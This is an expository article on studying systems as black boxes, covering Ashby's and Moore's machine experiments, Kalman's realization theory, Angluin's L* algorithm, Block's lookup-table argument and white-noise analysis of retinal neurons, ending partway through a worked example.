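# The Black-Box Approach in Neuroscience and Machine Learning

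## Black boxes, behaviour and mechanism

The black-box approach is a way of studying a system through its inputs and outputs, without looking at the parts in between. Neuroscientists use it on neurons and brains, psychologists on minds, engineers on circuits and industrial plant, and machine-learning researchers on trained networks. Sometimes they use it because they cannot get inside the system. In other cases they could, but the system has too many parts to follow, or their question does not depend on those parts.

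How much such a study can establish depends on which internal mechanisms could have produced the same observations. The observations show only what those mechanisms have in common, so they identify the kind of mechanism only when no other kind could have produced them. Two systems are *observationally equivalent* if no experiment of the permitted kind can tell them apart.

### Inputs, outputs and the parts between them

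An *input* is any outside event that changes the system, and an *output* is any change that the system makes in its surroundings. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave similarly broad definitions and counted as behaviour any change in an object that an observer can detect from outside. In practice, an investigator picks a few inputs and outputs, such as flashes of light and the electrical pulses of one neuron, or typed questions and typed answers, and the findings hold for that selection.

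A supermarket cash register's inputs are the prices the cashier keys in, and its output is the figure on the display. The "total" key brings up £7 for one customer and £31 for the next, so the output depends on more than the latest key press. The register holds a running total, which is its *internal state*. A system's internal state is whatever the past has left inside it that affects what it does next. The *input-output function* is the rule that determines the output for each input or, if the system has an internal state, for each sequence of inputs. The *mechanism* is the system's parts, their connections and the steps by which they produce the behaviour.

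The parts of interest in brains and machine-learning models are usually *units*, which are single neurons in a brain or single artificial neurons in a model. An artificial neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function φ to the sum, so its output is φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). A *network* is a set of units in which the outputs of some serve as inputs to others, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs are close to the ones its builders want. In a brain, the closest equivalent to a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction where one neuron acts on another.

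A *black box* is a system that one studies only through its inputs and outputs. A cash register is a black box to a customer who sees only the prices entered and the total displayed. It is a *grey box* to a repairer who knows that the keypad feeds an adding circuit, which feeds a memory and a display, but does not know how the adding circuit works. Some of the inside of a grey box is known, and the rest has to be inferred from data. The register is a *white box* to the manufacturer, whose full circuit diagram shows all the parts and connections. The same register can be all three at once because the colour describes the investigator's access to the system. Access does not imply understanding, so the register is still a white box even if its circuit diagram runs to a thousand pages and nobody can understand it.

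### Predicting, describing, explaining

People study black boxes with at least three aims, and success at one of them is easy to mistake for success at another.

The least demanding aim is to predict the behaviour. A shop manager who wants to forecast the size of a bill can multiply the number of items by their average price and will often come close, although the register doesn't calculate the bill this way. A prediction can even rely on something that doesn't contribute to the behaviour. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of a speedometer, whose pointer is an excellent guide to a car's speed but plays no part in making the car move.

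Describing the input-output function requires more than predicting the recorded outputs, because the function also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a shop takes 10% off any bill above £200, but no customer on record has spent that much. Adding up the prices predicts every recorded bill correctly, but it is the wrong function because it leaves out the discount. The mistake would show only when a customer spent more than £200, however many smaller bills were recorded.

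A description can also be accurate without being readable. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, discusses models of the form

neural response = f(external state),

where f is the rule that links, say, an image to the firing of a neuron in the visual system. Researchers now often fit an artificial network to such data, because a network can approximate any nonlinear function. In the cases that Chirimuuta examines, the network's units do not stand for real neurons, even roughly. The fitted network computes something close to f, but f remains buried in the weights and nobody gets a formula to look at. (How much understanding a model of this kind provides is a matter of dispute.) Engineers have a name for the wider activity: *system identification*, which Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, defines as building mathematical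 models of dynamic systems from observed input-output data.

The third aim, identifying the mechanism, has a much higher standard. According to van Bree, an explanation must give both the steps of the computation and the physical parts that carry them out, so neither a list of neurons and synapses nor a computer model with no tie to neural detail is enough. The steps must also be the ones the brain actually takes. A circuit that produces the same behaviour by other steps shows only how the behaviour could arise. Van Bree proposes intervention as a test. Someone who knows the mechanism should be able to alter the parts so that the system gives output B where it would have given output A. A purely black-box study cannot run this test because it has no access to the parts.

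Van Bree complains that cognitive neuroscientists often speak of a "mechanism" when they have found only that a brain event accompanies a mental process, or that disturbing the event disturbs the process. Such findings narrow down where and when a mechanism operates, but they do not explain how its parts interact to produce the process.

### Marr's three levels

The cash register example comes from David Marr, a vision scientist whose book *Vision* (1982) set out three levels at which one has to understand any machine that processes information.

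The top level, computation, describes what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds, and Marr derives the reason from what shoppers would accept as a fair bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and so should buying an item and then returning it. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Marr says that these conditions define addition, but other functions also satisfy them, so reasoning about what a system is for may not identify a single function. For example, a register that combined prices x and y into the cube root of x³ + y³ would meet all the conditions, yet it would charge about £4.50 for a £3 item and a £4 item together. Ruling it out takes a further condition, such as that each extra penny on an item's price adds a penny to the bill.

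Below that is the level of representation and algorithm, which describes the form in which the machine holds information and the steps it uses to transform it. A register can work in decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying when a column passes 9, or it can work in binary. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which applies Marr's scheme to machine learning, shows the sum 89 + 12 = 101 in binary as 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. Both methods give the same answer using different symbols and steps.

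The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child adding with a pencil may use the same carrying procedure that the transistors in a shop's cash register implement. Marr also mentions a computer, built from a children's wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by a standard unbeatable procedure.

The table sets his example beside one from He and colleagues, a language model (a network trained on text) that completes sentences.

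| Level | Cash register | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Adds prices, because addition gives a fair bill | Completes sentences grammatically |
| Representation and algorithm | Decimal digits, added from the right with a carry | Finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, chooses the verb to match |
| Implementation | Gears or transistors | A particular set of units that encode the subject's number |

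The number of levels is partly a matter of convenience. Marr had earlier counted four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with a separate level for the choice of mechanisms to carry out an algorithm. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so an answer at one leaves many possible answers at the others.

Behaviour is the most direct evidence about the top level, because a record of inputs and outputs is a sample of the mapping that level describes. Marr also asked why a system computes that mapping, which the record doesn't show. Receipts can show that a cash register adds, but not why a shop would want it to. Correct answers reveal little about the algorithm, because every correct algorithm gives them, so mistakes are more informative. For example, many programming languages give 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, from which an outsider can infer that the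 machine stores fractions in binary.

Marr relied on behavioural evidence himself. He tied psychophysics, the measurement of how perception varies with the physical stimulus, more closely to the level of algorithm than to those of computation or hardware, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes to recover depth. They later concluded, mainly from psychophysical evidence, that the brain does not use it, and the best support for their second algorithm also came from psychophysics. Their theory of what the brain computes did not change. Behaviour can sometimes provide evidence about the hardware too. People can match any colour with a mixture of three primaries, which Marr attributes mainly to the three types of cone, the colour-sensitive cells in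 the human eye.

### Sealed and opaque systems

People use "black box" for two different kinds of system. A system is *sealed* if the investigator cannot access its parts, and *opaque* if the investigator can inspect them but still cannot say how they produce the behaviour.

The human brain has tens of billions of neurons, and implanted electrodes record only a tiny fraction of them. Researchers can still decode enough activity from the motor cortex, which helps to direct movement, to steer a cursor or a robotic arm, even though most of the cells involved go unrecorded. Anatomists also know a good deal about which brain regions connect, so for many purposes the brain is a grey box, a system whose internal workings are partly known.

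A commercial language model is a black box for a different reason. Its weights could physically be read, but the company keeps them on its own computers, and a customer only sends in text and gets text back. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), lists such secrecy, by companies or states, as one of three sources of opacity in algorithms that classify and rank people. The second is the observer's technical illiteracy. The third comes from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate, and it remains even when nothing is secret and the observer is an expert.

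The developer of the model is in that last position. The developer can print out every weight, but the largest systems have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers (mostly weights) that training sets. A single weight, say 0.037 between two units, means almost nothing alone, because its effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Chirimuuta quotes the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who write that researchers know an artificial network's complete wiring, the behaviour of each unit, the learning rule and the whole training history, but that "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us". She concludes that such networks are not literally black boxes. In the terms used here, they are opaque white boxes to their developers.

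She takes her test of opacity from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. A simple linear model of a visual neuron is intelligible in this sense, because anyone who knows the model can tell that more light on the excitatory part of the neuron's field of view will raise the predicted response. Running the calculation is often the only way to find out how a large trained network will respond. For de Regt, intelligibility depends on scientists' skills and background knowledge, so a network that is opaque now may not stay opaque.

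The two obstacles also call for different remedies. A company can quickly open a model to inspection by publishing its weights, but the model remains as hard to understand as before. Biology offers a rough parallel in the worm *C. elegans*, for which researchers have mapped every neuron and its connections. The map alone, He and colleagues point out, was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. The worm is a less clear case than an artificial network, though, because a wiring map shows which cells connect but omits much of how each connection behaves.

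### Where the idea came from

The black box began as a piece of electrical equipment. In a preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, the book that named the study of control and communication in animals and machines, Wiener (1948) defined it as an apparatus, for example one with two input and two output terminals, that performs a definite operation on the present and past of the input voltage. The investigator may know nothing about the structure that performs this operation. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison (1994) traces Wiener's general outlook to his wartime work on a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. The ideas of feedback and black boxes associated with the device became Wiener's model for understanding the universe at large.

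During the war, Rosenblueth and colleagues had already separated the study of an object's behaviour from that of its internal organisation. They found that machines and animals behave in much the same way but are organised very differently. They compared a television set, which builds its picture by scanning some 20 million points a second one after another, with the human eye, in which about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods work simultaneously.

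Petrick recounts in *Building the Black Box* how cyberneticians extended the engineers' concept in the 1950s and 1960s and applied it across a range of sciences. Wiener described a way to copy a black box without opening it, by feeding the same random electrical noise into the black box and into a set of white boxes, his term for circuits built to a known plan. The average product of the black box's output and each white box's output determines how much that white box contributes to the copy. The finished assembly does what the black box does, "even though its internal structure may be vastly different".

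W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, devoted a chapter of his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to the black box, asking which properties of its contents an experimenter can discover. The same year, the American mathematician Edward Moore wrote that an experimenter who has only a machine's inputs and outputs is like a psychiatrist, while one who may open the machine is like a brain surgeon. Both men showed that some questions about the inside of a machine cannot be answered from its inputs and outputs alone, however long the experiment lasts.

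## What inputs and outputs can prove about the inside

Ashby used a small invented machine to show how far a black-box study can go. The machine accepts two inputs, α and β, and displays one of four outputs, f, g, h or j. An experimenter writes down the input and the output at 17 successive moments:

| Moments | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | α α α α α | β β β α α | β α β β α | β α |
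| Output | g j f f f | f h h h j | f h j f h | j f |

At the first moment the input is α and the output is g, and at the second the output is j, so α with g led to j. The record contains 16 such steps, and sorting them shows what followed each combination of input and output.

| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α | f (3 times) | j (once) | j (3 times) | f (twice) |
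| β | h (3 times) | never tried | h (twice) | f (twice) |

No cell contains two different letters, so in every case recorded so far, the present input and output determine the next output. The experimenter can therefore predict the machine's output without guessing what is inside it.

Ashby concluded that, once the inputs and outputs are fixed, a black box yields only what an experimenter can get by recoding the record, "all that, and nothing more". Recoding covers any sorting, counting or calculation. An engineer who recognises the casing and remembers the circuit diagram knows more, but that knowledge came from outside the record. Even predicting from the table requires assuming that the machine will keep behaving as it has so far. For α with g, this assumption rests on one observation.

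The blank cell will probably stay blank, because none of the recorded steps leads to g and the experimenter has no known way of returning the machine there to try β. Ashby called such states inaccessible. An enemy mine that explodes under examination cannot return to its earlier state, and neither can an animal that has learned something. A psychologist can start again with a fresh animal, but only by assuming that the two animals are alike.

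Two different letters in one cell would have meant that something outside the record also affected the next output. Ashby suggested that the experimenter could then either record more variables or give up exact prediction and look for regularities in averages. In an example of the first approach, a chemist's erratic results become regular once the chemist accounts for traces of chloride.

### One behaviour, many circuits

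A complete table still leaves the wiring open, which Ashby showed with relays. A relay is a switch that an electric current operates. Suppose that current must flow from point p to point q only when two relays, X and Y, are both on. The obvious circuit has a contact x, which closes when X is on, followed by a contact y, which closes when Y is on. An engineer could also put x first and then two routes side by side, one through y and the other through a contact that closes when X is *off*. The extra route never carries current, because X has to be on for current to reach it. In the algebra of switches, where x̄ means "X is off",

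x(x̄ + y) = xy.

Further useless contacts give further circuits, and Ashby credited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, with showing that the supply is endless.

Two relays have only four combinations of on and off, so an experimenter can quickly try them all and learn the whole input-output function, but will be no more certain about the circuit than before. More tests of the same kind cannot help. Measuring something else, such as the heat each contact gives off, might help, but that changes which outputs the experimenter can observe.

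The choice of measurements affects what counts as a connection. A radio has one pattern of connections for someone who sends currents through it and another for someone who pushes and pulls its parts. Ashby pointed out that an insulator joins two parts firmly mechanically but separates them electrically.

### States that no experiment reveals

In Ashby's first example, the output showed everything that mattered about the machine's state. Moore's 1956 paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, is about machines that can give the same output in different internal states. At each step, the current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. Moore's best-known example has four states.

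| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q₁ | 0 | q₄ | q₃ |
| q₂ | 0 | q₁ | q₃ |
| q₃ | 0 | q₄ | q₄ |
| q₄ | 1 | q₂ | q₂ |

The experimenter in this example has the table but does not know which state the machine started in. Moore distinguished a *simple experiment*, on one copy of the machine, from a *multiple experiment*, on several copies that all start in the same state. Two states are *indistinguishable* if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both.

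Any two states in the table can be distinguished. Input 0 separates q₁ from q₂, because the next output is 1 from q₁ and 0 from q₂. Input 1 separates q₁ from q₃ in a similar way. Suppose, however, that the machine starts in q₁ and the experimenter has only one copy. If the first input is 0, the machine goes to q₄, as it would have from q₃, and no later output can show which of the two it started in. If the first input is 1, it goes to q₃, as it would have from q₂, and the same problem arises. The experimenter can therefore distinguish q₁ from q₂ or from q₃, but not from both.

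With two copies of the machine, the experimenter can solve this problem by giving 0 to one and 1 to the other. With one copy, the outputs before and after a single input always identify the machine's current state, so only its past remains uncertain.

Physicists and computer scientists have compared this result with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because in both cases making one measurement rules out making another. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) starts from this comparison. However, Moore's machine always has a definite starting state, and an experimenter could identify it with a second copy of the machine in the same state.

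In *Glanville's 'Black Box'* (2020), Nizami points out that the rules for the output and the next state are both fixed and simple, and argues that combining them can make a machine unpredictable. That claim is too strong for this machine, because an experimenter who has the table needs only one input to determine the machine's state and can predict its behavior perfectly from then on.

### The smallest machine that fits

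Experimenters usually have to work out the table themselves. Imagine a lamp with a single button that turns it on and off. Each press turns a toothed wheel inside the lamp by one notch. The wheel might have two positions, "on" and "off", or it might have four, or a hundred, alternating between off and on. All these lamps behave the same way, so pressing the button can never show how many positions the wheel has.

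Moore proved that such a family of machines has exactly one smallest member, ignoring the names of the states. His theorem applies to *strongly connected* machines, in which some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. An engineer who has the table of one machine can find the smallest member by merging all indistinguishable states. The four-position wheel shrinks to two states because its two "off" positions have identical futures, as do its two "on" positions.

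The lamp's behaviour shows that it has at least two states, because a machine with one state could never change its output. It cannot show that the real lamp is the smallest machine that behaves this way. Calude and colleagues extended the uniqueness result to machines with no designated starting state, using only the machines' responses. They also gave an example of two ten-state machines that can reproduce each other's outputs, although the states of one cannot be matched to those of the other in a way that preserves both outputs and transitions.

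Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given exactly the same results but would behave differently in a later test. The idea of the proof is that if the experimenter pressed the lamp's button a thousand times, a lamp with a counter inside could work normally for a thousand presses and then stay dark. The same argument applies to a multiple experiment, because the counter only has to outlast the longest sequence.

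Such a counter needs enough states to keep count, so it is very useful to know a limit on the number of states. Suppose the experimenter knows that the lamp has at most ten states. The experimenter looks at the lamp, presses the button ten times, looking again after each press, and sees it alternate throughout. Over those eleven looks, at least one state must have come up twice. The lamp looked the same both times, so the two visits were an even number of presses apart. Because there is only one button, the lamp must keep repeating the sequence of states between those visits, so it will always alternate.

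The same reasoning works for machines with more inputs. A machine with at most four states, two inputs and two outputs must match one of 4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576 possible tables. If two of these tables behave differently from their starting states, a sequence of at most six inputs shows the difference. An experimenter with 64 copies could give each a different sequence of six 0s and 1s and would then know how the machine responds to every sequence, however long, from that starting state. Moore proved that one copy of a strongly connected machine is enough if the experiment is long enough. The number of copies needed to try every sequence rises steeply with the limit on states, reaching about 275 billion for a limit of 20.

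### Filters in series and in parallel

Many systems change continuously instead of in steps, and they raise the same problem. Ashby described a heavy wheel, which the experimenter turns through a spring while a trough of liquid slows it down, and an electrical circuit made of a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With suitable values for the parts, both obey the equation

a·z″ + b·z′ + c·z = w,

where w is the input, z is the output, z′ is the rate at which z changes and z″ is the rate at which z′ changes. Someone who could see only the dials would never discover which was which.

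Engineers often describe a system of this kind by its *transfer function*, the ratio of output to input after the Laplace transform has turned both into functions of a variable s. For a system that starts at rest, multiplying by s corresponds to taking a rate of change. The transfer function 1/(s+1) describes a filter whose output x obeys dx/dt = −x + u, where u is the input. After a brief input pulse, x fades as e⁻ᵗ. The output of the filter 1/(s+5) fades five times as fast, as e⁻⁵ᵗ. If one filter feeds the other, their transfer functions multiply, and if both receive the same input and a device adds their outputs, the transfer functions add.

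Suppose that an experimenter finds the response

1/((s+1)(s+5)).

The box may contain the slow filter followed by the fast one. It may equally contain the fast filter followed by the slow one, because the order makes no difference to a product. It may also contain two parallel branches, neither of which feeds the other, because

1/((s+1)(s+5)) = ¼ × [1/(s+1) − 1/(s+5)].

(Over a common denominator, the bracket has (s+5) − (s+1) = 4 on top, which cancels the quarter.)

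All three boxes answer a brief pulse of unit size with (e⁻ᵗ − e⁻⁵ᵗ)/4, a curve that rises from zero, peaks after about 0.4 units of time and then fades. In a linear system that starts at rest, the response to a pulse determines the response to every other input, since any input amounts to a rapid succession of pulses of different sizes. No cleverly chosen input can therefore separate the three boxes. A probe between the two filters could, because after a pulse the signal there would fade as e⁻ᵗ in one series arrangement and as e⁻⁵ᵗ in the other. (Psychologists face a similar difficulty when they ask whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once.)

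### What a linear response determines

The general theory comes from the control engineer Rudolf Kalman. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked which systems could have generated an observed response, and called any such system a *realization* of it. He wrote a linear system as

dx/dt = Fx + Gu, y = Hx.

Here u is the input, y is the output, and x is the list of state variables, the numbers that make up the internal state. F is a table of numbers that describes how the state variables affect one another's rates of change. G describes how the input affects those rates, and H describes how the state variables combine to make the output.

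The same behaviour has many such descriptions. An engineer can take any table of numbers T whose effect can be reversed by another table, T⁻¹, and replace x with new state variables Tx. The behaviour stays the same if F becomes TFT⁻¹, G becomes TG and H becomes HT⁻¹, because the extra factors cancel between input and output.

In the parallel box, let p and q be the outputs of the slow and fast branches:

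dp/dt = −p + u, dq/dt = −5q + u, y = (p − q)/4.

Now take x₁ = p and x₂ = (p − q)/4 as the state variables instead. A line of algebra gives

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −5x₂ + x₁, y = x₂,

which describes the slow filter feeding the fast one. In the first pair of equations neither state variable affects the other, but in the second pair x₁ affects x₂. Sontag, in *Some Remarks on Input Choices for Biochemical Systems*, notes that a zero in such equations stands for an interaction that does not exist. A change of variables can remove the zero, and so an absent connection in one realization may be present in another.

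Kalman proved that, for systems whose properties stay constant over time, changes of this kind relate all the smallest realizations of a given response. A property is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would determine it. In the filter example, the minimum number of state variables (two) and their rates of decay (1 and 5) are identifiable because no choice of T alters them, but the connections are not identifiable.

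Sontag gives a biochemical case with a single state variable, the concentration x of a substance such as bound receptors on a cell:

dx/dt = −ax + bu, y = cx.

An input produces a substance with strength b, the substance disappears at rate a, and a reporter signal registers it with strength c. Input-output experiments can identify a and the product bc, but never b and c separately, because doubling b and halving c leaves every output unchanged. That change is equivalent to measuring the substance in different units. (The weights of artificial networks have similar symmetries.) Some knowledge of the inside can narrow the possibilities. If bc is 1 and a rough laboratory test places c between 0.01 and 0.1, then b must lie between 10 and 100.

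A real system may be larger than the smallest one with the same response, and Kalman's theory also covers the parts that do not appear in the response. He divided the state variables of a linear system into four groups, according to whether the input can affect them and whether they can affect the output. The response identifies only the group that meets both conditions. Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, gives a system with one state variable in each group. Its transfer function is 1/(s+1), which omits three of the four variables.

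Kalman's example is an electrical network with two branches, one containing a coil and the other a capacitor. If the values of the parts match in the right way and the network starts with no stored energy, the current is always proportional to the voltage, as it would be in a resistor. The coil and the capacitor still store and release energy, but their effects on the total current cancel.

Hidden parts of a system can be dangerous, because a quantity that doesn't reach the output may still grow until something breaks. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed numerous inaccurate analyses of stability on engineers who took the transfer function for a full description of the system. Kalman found that in systems whose properties change over time, even the smallest realizations can differ in stability, with one stable and another unstable.

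Kalman judged that his main result and Moore's theorem on the smallest machine concern the same abstract facts. Merging indistinguishable states in Moore's theory corresponds to leaving out whatever cannot affect the output in Kalman's, and strong connection corresponds to the requirement that the input can reach every part of the state. In both theories, the smallest system is unique only up to a relabelling. But in a linear system, the relabelling can mix the state variables, so it may change which parts seem to be connected.

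Both theories assume that the experimenter can apply any input. Sontag shows how much can depend on this with a nonlinear system of two substances that break down at the same unknown rate λ:

dx/dt = −λx + u², dz/dt = −λz + u, y = x + u(A − z),

where A is a known constant. Suppose that the experimenter switches the input on at a level u₀ and leaves it there. Then x is always u₀ times z, the two cancel, and the output is Au₀ whatever the value of λ. Repeating the experiment at a thousand different levels would reveal nothing about λ. A single short pulse reveals it at once, because after the input returns to zero the output is just x, which decays at rate λ. So λ is identifiable from pulses and not from steps, although the system is the same.

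### Learning a machine by asking questions

Trying every sequence of inputs becomes infeasible as machines grow, but an experimenter who uses earlier answers to choose each new test can do much better. The American computer scientist Dana Angluin proved this for *finite automata*, machines with a limited number of states that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced an algorithm called L* that finds the smallest correct automaton.

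L* relies on a "teacher" to answer two kinds of question, described in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. A *membership query* asks whether the machine accepts a particular string. For a physical machine, this means resetting it, entering the string and looking at the output. An *equivalence query* asks whether a complete guess at the machine is right. If it is wrong, the teacher has to supply a counterexample, a string that one accepts and the other rejects.

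Another one-button lamp is lit only at the start and after every third press. L* first queries zero, one and two presses and gets the answers lit, dark and dark. The simplest guess is a two-state machine that starts lit, goes dark at the first press and stays dark. The teacher rejects this guess and gives three presses as a counterexample, since the lamp is then lit again. L* had treated one press and two presses as leading to the same state, but one more press leaves the lamp dark in the first case and lit in the second. It therefore adds a column for whether the lamp is lit after one more press.

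| Presses so far | Lit now? | Lit after one more press? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

The rows for zero and three presses are the same, so L* treats them as one state. Three different rows remain, which gives a three-state machine, and the teacher accepts it. L* applies Moore's idea of indistinguishable states by counting two histories as the same state until a test separates them.

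Every counterexample exposes at least one state that the guess lacked. If the smallest correct machine has n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries, and the total work is polynomial in n and the length of the counterexamples. Membership queries alone can never rule out a machine that differs from the guess on some longer, untested string. A learner with only equivalence queries would eventually succeed by trying all possible machines in order, but *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* reports a proof that no method using only these queries can succeed in polynomial time.

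L* is consistent with Moore's theorem about finite experiments because it relies on equivalence queries, which supply information that no finite experiment could. Experimenters can use a real black box to answer membership queries, but they can't ask it whether a theory about it is correct in every case, so they often use random tests instead. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987), Angluin compared equivalence queries with learning from random samples, which aims for a guess that is probably almost right. A guess that is wrong on more than 1% of the strings an experimenter might draw has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 random tests. Passing is therefore useful evidence about typical strings but weak evidence about rare ones. For example, if a lock opens for only one ten-digit code, 500 random codes will almost certainly all fail, which would wrongly suggest that the lock never opens.

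The need for a reset is easier to remove. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later developed versions of the method that instead of a reset use a *homing sequence*, a series of inputs whose outputs identify the state the machine has reached. In Moore's four-state machine, a single input is enough.

### The lookup table

The most extreme alternative to any proposed mechanism is a machine with every answer stored in advance. Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy described one in their preface to *Automata Studies*, the 1956 volume that included Moore's paper. They were discussing Alan Turing's proposal to count a machine as thinking if its typed conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. They observed that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" could look up a response for every possible combination of an input and everything that came before it. The machine would satisfy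 Turing's criterion but would not fit the ordinary idea of thinking.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block turned this possibility into a detailed argument. He first strengthened the behavioural test, because human judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and returning stock replies, impressed people although it was only about 200 lines long. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered instead the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody actually makes.

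Block then imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. For an hour at least, it has the full capacity that the definition requires, yet Block finds it obvious that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, though he allows that Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could be fully intelligent.

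*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes the last step. It agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows this. If that is right, Block has not described two systems with the same relevant behaviour, one intelligent and one not. But whatever one calls intelligent, a table could still in principle reproduce any finite set of responses that some other process generated.

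The usual objection is that the table would be impossibly large. Suppose a judge could make only ten different remarks at each turn, far fewer than any real judge could. A conversation of 100 turns could then go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the table would need a reply for each, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, not that anybody could build it. That seems a fair reply, because his claim is about what intelligence *is*.

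The objection is much stronger when we ask what an actual box contains. A laptop that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour, whatever direction it takes, cannot contain the complete table, so it must produce its replies in some more compact way. Knowing the laptop's size narrows down what could be inside, as a limit on the number of states does for Moore's machines. But it rules out only the complete table. A program could store millions of common exchanges and cover the gaps with simple rules, as Weizenbaum's did on a tiny scale, and ordinary questions might not reveal the difference.

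## Describing a neuron by its responses to stimuli

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is convenient to study as a black box. Experimenters can control its input, a pattern of light, and its output leaves through a single class of neuron, the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Ganglion cells respond with *spikes*, brief electrical pulses that are all nearly alike, so a record of one cell's output is a list of the times at which it fired. Photoreceptors and three classes of intermediate neuron process the signal before it reaches the ganglion cells, but the record does not include their activity.

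Physiologists traditionally tested such cells with flashed spots or drifting stripes, varying one or two features at a time. This covers very few of the possible inputs. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives the example of a coarse colour display with 256 squares that changes 75 times a second. If the cell's response depends on the last 200 milliseconds, or 15 frames, the relevant input at any moment is 256 × 3 × 15 = 11,520 numbers. Trying every combination, as one can with a four-state machine, is impossible, so white-noise analysis samples the combinations at random.

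### Averaging what came before each spike

The experimenter shows the cell a flickering checkerboard of *white noise*, in which the brightness of every square in every frame is an independent random draw. An electrode records the cell's spikes during the flicker. The experimenter then takes the stretch of flicker just before each spike and averages these stretches.

To write this as a formula, divide time into short bins. Let s_t be the list of stimulus values leading up to bin t, measured as differences from the mean brightness, and let f_t be the number of spikes in that bin. The *spike-triggered average* is

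a = (Σ s_t f_t) / (Σ f_t),

where both sums run over all the bins. The result is a short film. A square that has no effect on the cell is bright before a spike as often as it is dark, so it averages out to grey. For one macaque ganglion cell, Chichilnisky found a bright patch with a faint dark ring around it, 45 milliseconds before the spike, and nothing but grey earlier than about 200 milliseconds. The cell therefore tended to fire just after that patch of the screen had brightened. The patch and its ring are the cell's *receptive field*, the region in which light affects its firing.

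### The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model

To get from this average to a prediction, one has to assume something about how the cell turns light into spikes. The usual assumption is the *linear-nonlinear-Poisson model*, which has three stages. A linear filter w multiplies each stimulus value by a weight and adds the products, giving a single number, w·s. A fixed function N converts that number into a firing rate:

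rate = N(w·s).

N can have almost any shape, so it can include a threshold below which the cell stays silent or a ceiling on its firing rate. Finally, a Poisson process produces spikes at random at the resulting rate, regardless of when the previous spikes occurred.

If a cell fits this model, the spike-triggered average points in the same direction as w, provided the stimuli are *radially symmetric*, meaning that any two stimuli equally far from the mean are equally likely. Independent draws from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) satisfy this condition.

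The proof treats each stimulus as a point in space and w as an arrow from the origin. Every stimulus s has a mirror image s* on the opposite side of the arrow. The two are equally far from the origin, so they occur equally often, and w·s = w·s*, so the cell responds equally to both. When the experimenter averages them, the parts perpendicular to w cancel and only the part along w remains. The full average is made up of such pairs, so it also lies along w.

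The average recovers only the direction of w, because doubling w and halving the sensitivity of N would leave every prediction unchanged. Once the direction is known, the experimenter can easily estimate N by computing a·s for every bin, grouping bins with similar values and taking the mean spike count of each group.

The method also needs N to treat positive and negative values of w·s differently. Otherwise the average vanishes, as a very small example shows.

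### Two cells that see two squares

Suppose the stimulus is two squares, x and y, each equally likely to be bright (+1) or dark (−1). A "brightness cell" fires mostly when the squares are bright, and a "matching cell" fires only when they are the same.

| Stimulus (x, y) | Brightness cell fires | Matching cell fires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (+1, +1) | Always | Always |
| (+1, −1) | Half the time | Never |
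| (−1, +1) | Never | Never |
| (−1, −1) | Never | Always |

The four stimuli are equally common, so the brightness cell's spike-triggered average is

[1 × (1, 1) + ½ × (1, −1)] / 1½ = (1, ⅓).

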